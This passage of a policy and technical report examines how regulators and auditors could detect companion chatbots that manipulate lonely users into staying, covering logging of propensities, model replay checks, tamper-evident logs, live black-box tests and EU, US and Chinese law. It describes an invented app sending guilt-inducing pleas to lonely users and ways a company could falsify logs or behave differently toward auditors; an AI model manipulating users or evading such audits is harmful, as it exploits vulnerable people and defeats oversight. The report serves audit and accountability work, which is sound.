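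Two of these fields are easy to get wrong. Token probabilities must be the ones the system sampled from, after it applied settings such as temperature. Suppose a model gives the first word of a reply a probability of 0.8 for "Don't" and 0.2 for "Goodbye". If the app runs the model at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely words, the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1. "Goodbye" then has a propensity of 0.06 and needs a weight of 17, not 5. Outcomes should include explicit exits, such as deleting an account or cancelling a subscription, because someone who sends no messages for a month may be on holiday.

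A company that won't record everything could start with a minimum set.

| Set | Contents | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for a recommender | Identifier, time, action, propensity, version, experiment assignment, outcomes | Effects of policies that ignore context; the targeting effect; results of past tests |
| Minimum for a chat system | The same, but with the exact input and a runnable copy of each model version instead of the propensity | The same effects for types of reply, and uplift by group |
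| Full set for either | Every field in the first table | Also doubly robust estimates for recommenders, corrections for systems that learn, and long-term effects where there is enough overlap |

A company that will add only one field to an existing recommender log should add the propensity. In the invented example, the auditor recovered the 11-point effect from propensities even after the company had deleted the loneliness field. The minimum set of fields for a chat system is more intrusive, because the auditor has to rerun the model on people's conversations to find out how likely a plea was.

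### Recording each decision as it happens

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* measured the damage from several common logging faults, using data from the MSN home page. The researchers introduced each fault into the training data, trained a policy for choosing articles, and compared its estimated performance on the faulty data with that on clean test data. With correct logs, the two estimates agreed to within 5%.

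One test overrode 10% of the system's choices, as an editor might, but kept the original probabilities. The estimates then differed by a factor of 3. Deleting users' demographic details made the estimates differ by a factor of 2.4. Replacing 20% of browsing histories with default values, as if another process had changed them after the decision, made them differ by a factor of 1.2. The largest discrepancy, a factor of 8.7, came from including the chosen article in the context, which gave the model information that did not exist when the system made its choice.

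These figures concern training a policy, but an override can also ruin an audit. Suppose the companion app has a safety filter that replaces one plea in ten with a neutral goodbye, and the log records the final reply with the original reply's probability. The filter replaces 320 of the 3,200 pleas to lonely users, and the log gives those goodbyes a propensity of 0.8. It also replaces 120 of the 1,200 pleas to other users, and the log gives those goodbyes a propensity of 0.2. An auditor using plain weighting then estimates that 29.7% of users would stay if the app always pleaded and 24.2% if it never did. The estimated effect is 5.5 points, half the true one. The company can prevent this by logging both replies and the filter's rule.

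Every outcome should be recorded after the same fixed waiting period. The MSN service waited ten minutes after each decision before passing the result to its learning algorithm, so that articles that users clicked sooner would not look better than those they clicked later.

### What storage costs

A token probability takes four bytes, so a 2,000-token conversation needs 8 kB. A service with 100 million such conversations a day would add 0.8 TB a day, or 292 TB a year. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a full year's data would cost about $6,000 a month. This is an overestimate because the user wrote some of the tokens, and those need no stored probability.

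The context can take far more storage if the company saves the model's entire input again for every reply. Suppose the conversation has ten exchanges of equal length and the hidden instructions run to 5,000 tokens. The saved inputs would total 60,000 tokens, or about 240 kB at four bytes of text per token, which adds up to 24 TB a day. Saving each message only once takes 8 kB for the whole conversation, and the company needs only one copy of each version of the hidden instructions.

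Each record can then refer to these shared texts by a *hash*, a short code that software computes from the text and that changes if the text changes. A link to a database entry would be unsafe because the entry can change while the link stays the same. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* also uses references for repeated parts of the context, and reports that the whole service raised MSN's processor use per request by 4.9%. Computing overhead is therefore a weak reason for not keeping a usable log, and privacy is a much better one.

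### Checking the propensities

A detailed log can still be wrong, by accident or by design. In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) say that verifying propensities was one of the most critical steps in their work on a search engine's spelling corrections. They describe two simple tests that exposed faults in early versions of their data.

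The first test compares how often the system took an action with the sum of that action's logged probabilities. In the invented log, the probabilities of a plea add up to 0.8 × 4,000 + 0.2 × 6,000 = 4,400, which matches the number of pleas. With accurate probabilities, the count would usually fall between about 4,320 and 4,480. The auditor should repeat the test within groups. If the company had falsely recorded a 0.44 probability of a plea for everyone, the total would still match, but lonely users would have received 3,200 pleas instead of the expected 1,760.

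The second test averages 1 ÷ propensity over all records. With two possible replies, the average should be 2. This test misses the safety-filter fault, because each propensity still describes the choice the app originally made. Checking the weights for each reply separately reveals the fault. The mean weight is 0.9 for always pleading and 1.1 for never pleading, but both should be within about 0.03 of 1.

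Li and colleagues warn that such tests detect only some problems. If the company recorded 0.44 for everyone and deleted the loneliness field, the log would pass both tests.

A stricter check uses the *random seed*, the number from which software generates its random choices. The auditor reruns each choice with the logged seed and probabilities and checks whether the result matches the logged action. The MSN service computed each seed from the identifiers of the decision and the application. Without such a rule, a company might try several seeds until one produced a plea. The service also stored the order in which its algorithm processed events, so its engineers could rerun the learning. When they traced where a rerun diverged from the original, they sometimes found that the log had lost data.

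### Replaying a language model

Exact replay rarely works for language models, because small rounding differences between computers can change a word, and everything after it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with randomness turned off, and produced 80 different outputs. Their method allows for this noise:

1. Run the logged input and reply through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass. This gives a score for every possible token at each position.
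2. Use the logged seed to regenerate the random numbers that the system added to those scores when it chose each token.
3. Find the token with the highest total. If it is the logged token, the gap is zero. If not, the gap is the difference between the two totals.
4. Average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with honest runs on trusted hardware.

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. With only 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly identified models whose weights the provider had compressed to four bits. *IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on the same principle, that rounding errors follow a stable pattern while a substituted model deviates further from the reference.

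Subtle changes were harder to detect. For one of the three models tested, the standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the honest runs came from several types of hardware. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test altered prompts, but if a company deleted an instruction to plead from the stored context, the logged pleas should become much less likely on replay.

Without seeds, the auditor can check how probable the logged tokens are on average under the trusted model. This check needs five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults, and a dishonest company can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. The company could also store compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, or 1 to 4 TB a day for the service above. Fingerprints are less useful here because a company could write any reply, run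 it through the model and store a matching fingerprint.

### Missing and altered records

Replay can't reveal conversations that the company left out. To detect those, the auditor needs independent records, such as payments, donated chat histories or conversations held by the auditor's own test accounts. If the auditor has independent copies of 300 conversations and the company deleted 1% of all conversations at random, the chance of finding all 300 in the log is only 5%. But a company with something to hide would delete the worst conversations, so the 300 should include some that it would have a reason to remove.

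Tamper-evident storage makes later changes detectable. The company computes a short code, called a hash, from each record, then hashes the codes in pairs until one code remains that depends on all the records. If it gives that code to a regulator each day, altering or removing one of that day's records later will produce a code that doesn't match the regulator's copy. With this structure, called a *Merkle tree*, proving that a record is among 100 million others takes only 27 codes, or under 1 kB at the usual 32 bytes each. *Right to History* (2026) points out that the system protecting websites' security certificates already uses Merkle trees.

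Someone outside the company has to hold the daily codes. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a design that gives each recorded policy decision its own receipt but has no public witness service. Without one, a company could show different versions of a log to a regulator and a court.

A Merkle tree also preserves any records that were false when they were logged. As a partial solution, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the model inside secure hardware that signs a statement of which model and prompt it loaded. An outsider could then verify that statement, and that nobody changed the output afterwards, without seeing the model.

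### Testing the live system

An auditor can also compare the log with how the system behaves now. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2021) presents a test for rules of the form "the system should behave similarly for these two inputs". The test doesn't require access to the system's internals, and it needs no personal data because the inputs can describe invented users. For the companion app, the two users could be identical except that one seems lonely.

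Let x and x′ be the two inputs, and let θ(x) and θ(x′) be the parameters of the distributions from which the system draws its outputs. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: θ(x) = θ(x′)

H₁: θ(x) ≠ θ(x′)

The auditor collects m outputs for each input, estimates the parameters as t and t′, and reports a violation if:

(t − t′)ᵀ I(t) (t − t′) ≥ (2/m) × χ²ᵣ(1 − ε)

I(t) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how much information each output gives about the parameters. The last term is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε, where r is the number of parameters. If the system treats both users alike and m is large, the chance of a false accusation is at most ε.

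For the companion app, the only parameter is the probability of a plea, so I(t) = 1 ÷ (t(1 − t)). Suppose the auditor says goodbye 100 times as each user and receives 80 pleas as the lonely user and 20 as the other. The left side is 0.6² ÷ 0.16 = 2.25. With ε at 5%, the right side is 0.02 × 3.84 = 0.08, so the auditor reports a violation. If the first user received 20 pleas, the test would detect a difference of about 11 pleas or more.

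The guarantee applies to each run separately. An auditor who tested 50 pairs of users with ε at 5% would have a 92% chance of making at least one false accusation, and would need to lower ε to about 0.1% to keep that chance below 5%. The outputs must also be independent, so each goodbye must come from a fresh session. This makes it hard to test how the app responds to people who have used it for months.

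Passing the test doesn't prove that the system treats both users alike. A platform can pass by making both feeds more varied, which lowers the Fisher information, while keeping the same average difference between them. Cen and Shah see this as a useful incentive to show people diverse content, but some targeting could go undetected.

The test contains no data on how people respond, but Cen and Shah argue that it protects even "the most gullible user", a hypothetical person whose decisions depend on the feed as strongly as possible. In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2024) object that this person may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms. They average the estimated influence over many users and monitor it over time, but their method relies on the platform to supply the data and requires a reference feed. In *A User-Driven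 Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) suggest comparing each user's feed with what that person would see without filtering, such as posts in chronological order.

In an audit from logs, a live test is mainly useful as a cross-check. If the log shows a 0.8 probability of a plea for lonely users but the test account receives only 40 pleas in 100 goodbyes, the auditor should find out why. The app may have changed since the log was recorded, the test account may not have seemed lonely, or the log may be false.

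### If the company knows it is being audited

A company could also treat the auditor differently from its users. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies whether an auditor checking for fairness can detect this by knowing in advance roughly what honest answers would look like. This knowledge does not help if the company knows what the auditor expects, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and honest.

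Private knowledge works better. In the experiments, this was a set of examples whose correct answers the auditor knew. On one easy task, a large enough audit left almost no room to hide unfairness. On the other tasks, some unfairness remained hidden no matter how many questions the auditor asked.

Manipulation has no correct answers of this kind, but donated chat histories could serve a similar purpose, provided the company doesn't know who donated them. If the app sends pleading messages to donors but never to test accounts that resemble them, the auditor has grounds to investigate. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that a platform can change its model after an audit ends, so the auditor should repeat the comparison at unannounced times.

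## What the law requires and what regulators would have to add

None of the main laws on AI and online platforms in the EU, the US or China requires a company to keep the log specified above. Several give outsiders access to whatever records exist, or require companies to keep other kinds of records. Legal powers and the records a company happened to save therefore both affect what an auditor can estimate.

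### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply only to services the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission's list of 6 November 2026 includes TikTok, YouTube and X, but none of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited.

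ChatGPT is the only chatbot on the list. The Commission designated it on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is legally a search engine, because 159.1 million people in the EU use it to search the web each month. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT often answers without searching, and that it is unclear how far the duties apply to ordinary conversation. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess. An audit for manipulation may depend on that argument, because someone who talks to ChatGPT about feeling lonely may never trigger a search.

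Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds that this includes personal data, IT systems, testing environments and staff. The regulation mentions chat functions built on language models, and suggests methods such as examining logs, testing live systems and sampling from each group that personalisation creates. In the companion app, those groups would be lonely users and everyone else. If the records allowed it, an auditor with this access could estimate policy effects, test for targeting and replay the model.

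The auditor's task is narrower than its access, though. An Article 37 audit assesses compliance with the DSA, and its criteria start from benchmarks the company uses. If the company meets those benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about them, the verdict is "positive with comments". A company could therefore pass without anyone estimating an effect on users. The company also chooses the auditor, although the fee can't depend on the result and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

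Auditors sometimes reject a company's arguments. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. But they say that the year's risk assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. Google's latest assessments, for example, add unhealthy relationships with chatbots as a risk, but that doesn't measure the risk. ChatGPT's first audit report doesn't have to be complete until about the start of 2028, because the first audited period begins four months after designation and can last most of a year.

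### Requests from researchers

Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance. It also lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to users' mental wellbeing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 1 July 2025 sets out the details and gives examples of data researchers can request, including each person's history of exposure and engagement, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests on new features before deployment.

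Researchers can therefore ask for experiment data, but it is uncertain what they will get. The examples are in a recital, which guides interpretation but doesn't impose a duty. A company might also read "results" as a table of averages, but an auditor examining a new outcome needs to know which version each user received. Researchers should explicitly request those individual assignments. Commercial interests don't automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions of access.

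A company can also reply that the requested data do not exist. If it never recorded propensities, this is true, and a right of access does not help. The same regulation requires companies to supply codebooks and changelogs for the data they do share, which would at least help an auditor work out when the system changed.

Early applicants have had little success. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. It failed on five of seven points. They had not even proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They now advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's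 lawyers and security staff from the start.

The European Commission met platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first data access requests (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Regulators had not yet approved any application for non-public data by that September, according to Bruns's notes on a keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), but Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote the same month that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using such access to study Google's AI Overviews. Either way, successful requests were very rare. Bruns's notes also describe companies' data catalogues as superficial, so an applicant may not be able to find out beforehand whether a company stores propensities.

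The procedure is also slow. The regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and if the company later disputes the request, mediation can take another 60. Together that is 28 weeks, before any court challenge like those the law firm Matheson describes. Under the *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as published by the Law Reform Commission, a company must provide access once the Irish regulator has issued a request. This matters for OpenAI, whose EU base is in Ireland. But a company that deletes conversations after 30 days may no longer have the relevant ones. The European Commission can address this with retention orders, which it issued to TikTok in December 2024 and to X in January 2025.

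### The AI Act's logs

The AI Act's record-keeping rules seem closer to what an audit needs, but for most systems the Act does not specify which fields to record, and it does not mention propensities or experiment groups. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use such systems.

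These duties don't apply yet. The amendments of July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, they won't cover most companion apps, because companionship is not a listed use. Emotion recognition from biometric data is a listed use, so an app that detected sadness in a user's voice might have to keep logs, while one that inferred it from typed messages would not.

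The companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models can sign a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act's separate rules for models. The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must assess. One is harmful manipulation, meaning the distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must test their models and monitor them after release, and the code mentions privacy-preserving logging as one way to monitor them. The code doesn't specify a log from which an outsider could estimate effects, and it doesn't bind a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model.

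### The United States and China

US regulators mostly rely on demands for existing documents. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies profit from engagement. In 2026 it began a broader investigation. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026).

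Such demands could bring out a company's internal experiments, including those with embarrassing results. These experiments may be the most useful evidence available in the US. The demands can't recover probabilities that nobody recorded, but the FTC often settles cases on terms that require years of record-keeping, and it could use those terms to make a company log the probabilities or maintain a holdout.

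Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The promise implements a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 and could specify what a log must contain. The promise does not currently entitle the auditors to propensities or require them to look for manipulation.

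State laws on companion chatbots regulate particular behaviour. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. From July 2027 it will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret because it rises both when more users are in danger and when the software gets better at detecting danger. Legislators removed two provisions from an earlier version of the bill. One would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, and the other would have required operators to report how often a chatbot raised the subject of suicide.

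China comes closest to regulating how the invented app responds to goodbyes. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services, which barred companions from obstructing users who want to leave and required them to stop promptly when asked. The draft also required a safety assessment from services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, a far lower threshold than the DSA's. The final rules took effect in July 2026. Auditors can easily check a ban on obstructing exits from transcripts, without proving an effect. The ban would not cover an app that let people leave without protest but sent them guilt-inducing notifications an hour later.

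| Duty or power | Data covered | Who may see it | What it lets an auditor estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 37 audit | All data needed to assess compliance | Auditor hired by the company | Any effect the existing records can identify, though nobody has to estimate one |
| DSA, Article 40, regulators | Data needed to check compliance | Commission and national regulator | The same |
| DSA, Article 40, researchers | Data on systemic risks, including exposure histories and A/B tests | Vetted researchers | Effects of assignment in past tests; policy effects if propensities exist |
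| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (not yet in force) | Event logs of high-risk systems | Provider, user organisation, authorities on request | Rarely any effect, because the fields are left open |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Model tests, risk reports, serious incidents | EU's AI Office | Effects in trials before release |
| FTC demands | Existing documents, written answers, testimony | FTC | Effects in past tests, if the company kept the data |
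| White House accord | Not yet specified | Auditors hired by the companies | Nothing guaranteed |
| California's SB 243 | Yearly count of crisis referrals | State, which publishes the figures | No effect, only a frequency |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Safety assessments | Internet regulator | Nothing guaranteed |

### What is missing

All of these powers depend on what companies choose to record. Four kinds of record would make the largest difference.

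| Missing record | Position now | What a regulator would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Propensities | Some outsiders can see them if they exist | A duty to record them with each decision, or to estimate them soon afterwards by rerunning the model |
| Full context | Article 37 auditors can see it until the company deletes it | A duty to keep a small random sample of complete inputs for a fixed time |
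| Experiment records | Researchers can request A/B test results | A register of every test, including abandoned ones, with each user's assignment |
| Holdouts | No general duty | A power to order a holdout for a named practice |

Only the second row requires a company to keep what people wrote. Propensities and test assignments are numbers and labels, so companies could record much of what the estimates need without storing more conversation text. But propensities can also reveal private facts.

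### The case against a wider mandate

The main objection is that a duty to store intimate conversations creates an archive that others will want to use. In the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, for example, a US magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI protested that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026, finding that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected users sufficiently.

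Those users were not parties to the case, and most had no reason to expect that lawyers might read their chats. An audit mandate that left companies holding years of transcripts would invite similar demands from police, divorce lawyers and foreign governments. Anyone who stole the transcripts could also use them for blackmail.

The sample would also have been a poor basis for an audit. The order exposed a great deal of private text but did not provide the numbers needed to estimate an effect. An auditor could still have studied the conduct in detail, because at the rate in *Who's in Charge?*, 20 million conversations would contain about 15,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

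Removing names is not enough to make such text safe, because unusual details can still identify people, and an analyst may need those same details. Google recently lost a dispute over how to anonymise search logs that the EU is making it share with competitors. Its preferred method would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. Filtering rare conversations out of a companion app's log might likewise remove most of the evidence of serious harm.

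Data protection law limits what a mandate could demand. The DSA entitles users of very large platforms to a feed that isn't based on profiling. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that a platform should stop collecting data to profile people while they use that option, so a logging duty should not reintroduce that profiling. This makes it harder for an auditor to compare these users with everyone else, because people choose the option themselves and the profiles would help adjust for that choice.

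Companies also object on grounds of trade secrets and cost. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take these concerns seriously and recommend at least "black-box" access, which lets auditors send queries and see the outputs. This access reveals no code, is fairly cheap, works for any kind of model and produces evidence that clearly comes from the system. It may be enough to enforce a rule like China's draft ban on obstructing exits. But they accept that some audits need more, such as the probabilities behind a model's outputs. Queries from test accounts also can't show how real people respond.

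Storing logs is cheap by the earlier estimate, but staff, security and legal review would cost much more and would be hardest for small companies to afford. Yet exempting every service below the DSA's threshold would exempt all the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested.

### Safeguards and what they cost

*Secure rooms* let auditors analyse records without taking them away. The Commission's rules for vetted researchers already provide for this. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, restrict them to the approved data, record what they access and supply enough computing power. Secure rooms protect well against leaks, but the researchers still read people's conversations.

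Alternatively, the auditor can send a program to run on the company's servers and receive only the results, so no outsider sees transcripts or trade secrets. The auditor has to trust that the company ran the program on the real log, which is why a regulator should hold the daily codes that reveal later alterations. This method suits fixed calculations such as the targeting effect, but it is worse for discovering new tactics, because somebody has to read conversations to notice them.

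Published results can also reveal something about individuals, particularly in small groups. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise. It guarantees that including or excluding any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, with this scale:

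noise scale = most that one person can change the estimate ÷ ε

In the invented log, the largest weight is 5, so one goodbye can change the estimated effect of pleading by at most 5 ÷ 10,000, or 0.05 percentage points. If ε is 1, the noise has a 95% margin of 0.15 points, which is much smaller than the sampling margin of 2.5 points. But this amount of noise protects only a single goodbye. If one person may have said goodbye 30 times, protecting that person requires 30 times as much noise, which raises its margin to 4.5 points. The auditor could no longer reliably detect the app's 7-point effect, let alone the 2.2 points due to targeting.

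The error from privacy noise shrinks quickly as the log grows. With a million goodbyes, the margin from the noise is 0.045 points, while the sampling margin is still 0.25. Large companies can therefore use differential privacy for overall averages with little loss of precision. The loss is still large for small groups, and for auditors with many questions. If 20 estimates share the same privacy budget equally, each needs 20 times the noise, which raises the margin from the noise to 0.9 points in the larger log.

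*Short retention* best addresses the fear of surveillance. Within 30 days, a company could take a random sample of goodbyes and estimate their propensities by the replay method described earlier, with 200 runs for each. It would then delete the text and keep only the type of reply, the estimated propensity, the outcome and a pseudonym. For a true propensity of 0.2, the estimate would have a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points and would make the weights about 2% too large on average, which is a small loss of accuracy in exchange for not keeping the conversations.

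The drawback of deleting conversations is that nobody can later search them for a tactic they hadn't thought of. Archiving even one conversation in 10,000 for a year would help. A service with 100 million conversations a day would then hold about 3.7 million. At the rate found for Claude, roughly 2,800 of those would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

### What to require first

Regulators could most easily start with a register of experiments. Companies already run the tests, the register would not have to include any conversations, and companies could no longer disclose only the tests that suit them. Regulators should next require propensities from components that already calculate them, such as the software that chooses notifications or ranks videos. Estimating propensities for free text costs more because it means rerunning the model, so a regulator could require it only at specified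 moments, such as goodbyes, cancellations and offers to pay.

These duties should depend on what a service does as well as on its size. A companion app with 200,000 users may influence each user more than a search engine with 200 million users does. Small companies could keep the minimum set of fields for a sample of decisions, and a regulator could ask for more if transcripts or complaints showed signs of a problem.

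Holdouts need more caution, because the state would be ordering a company to treat some users differently from others. As in any experiment on suspected manipulation, the order should only withhold the practice, not add to it. It should also state the estimand, including the outcome to measure and the policy to compare against. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending, in which the two sides used different definitions of fairness. ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often, while its developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. A regulator who asked only whether an app was manipulative could expect the same kind of argument, with the company choosing whichever outcome and comparison policy made the app look best.

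The law also has to settle who bears the risk when records are missing. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which stands until someone disproves it. If the presumption is that an app has no effect, a company benefits from keeping a log too poor to show one. A regulator could reverse the presumption when transcripts already show the conduct and the company has failed to keep records the law required. The company could then rebut the new presumption by running a holdout. For the invented app, 600 users in each group would probably be enough to test whether it has an effect.
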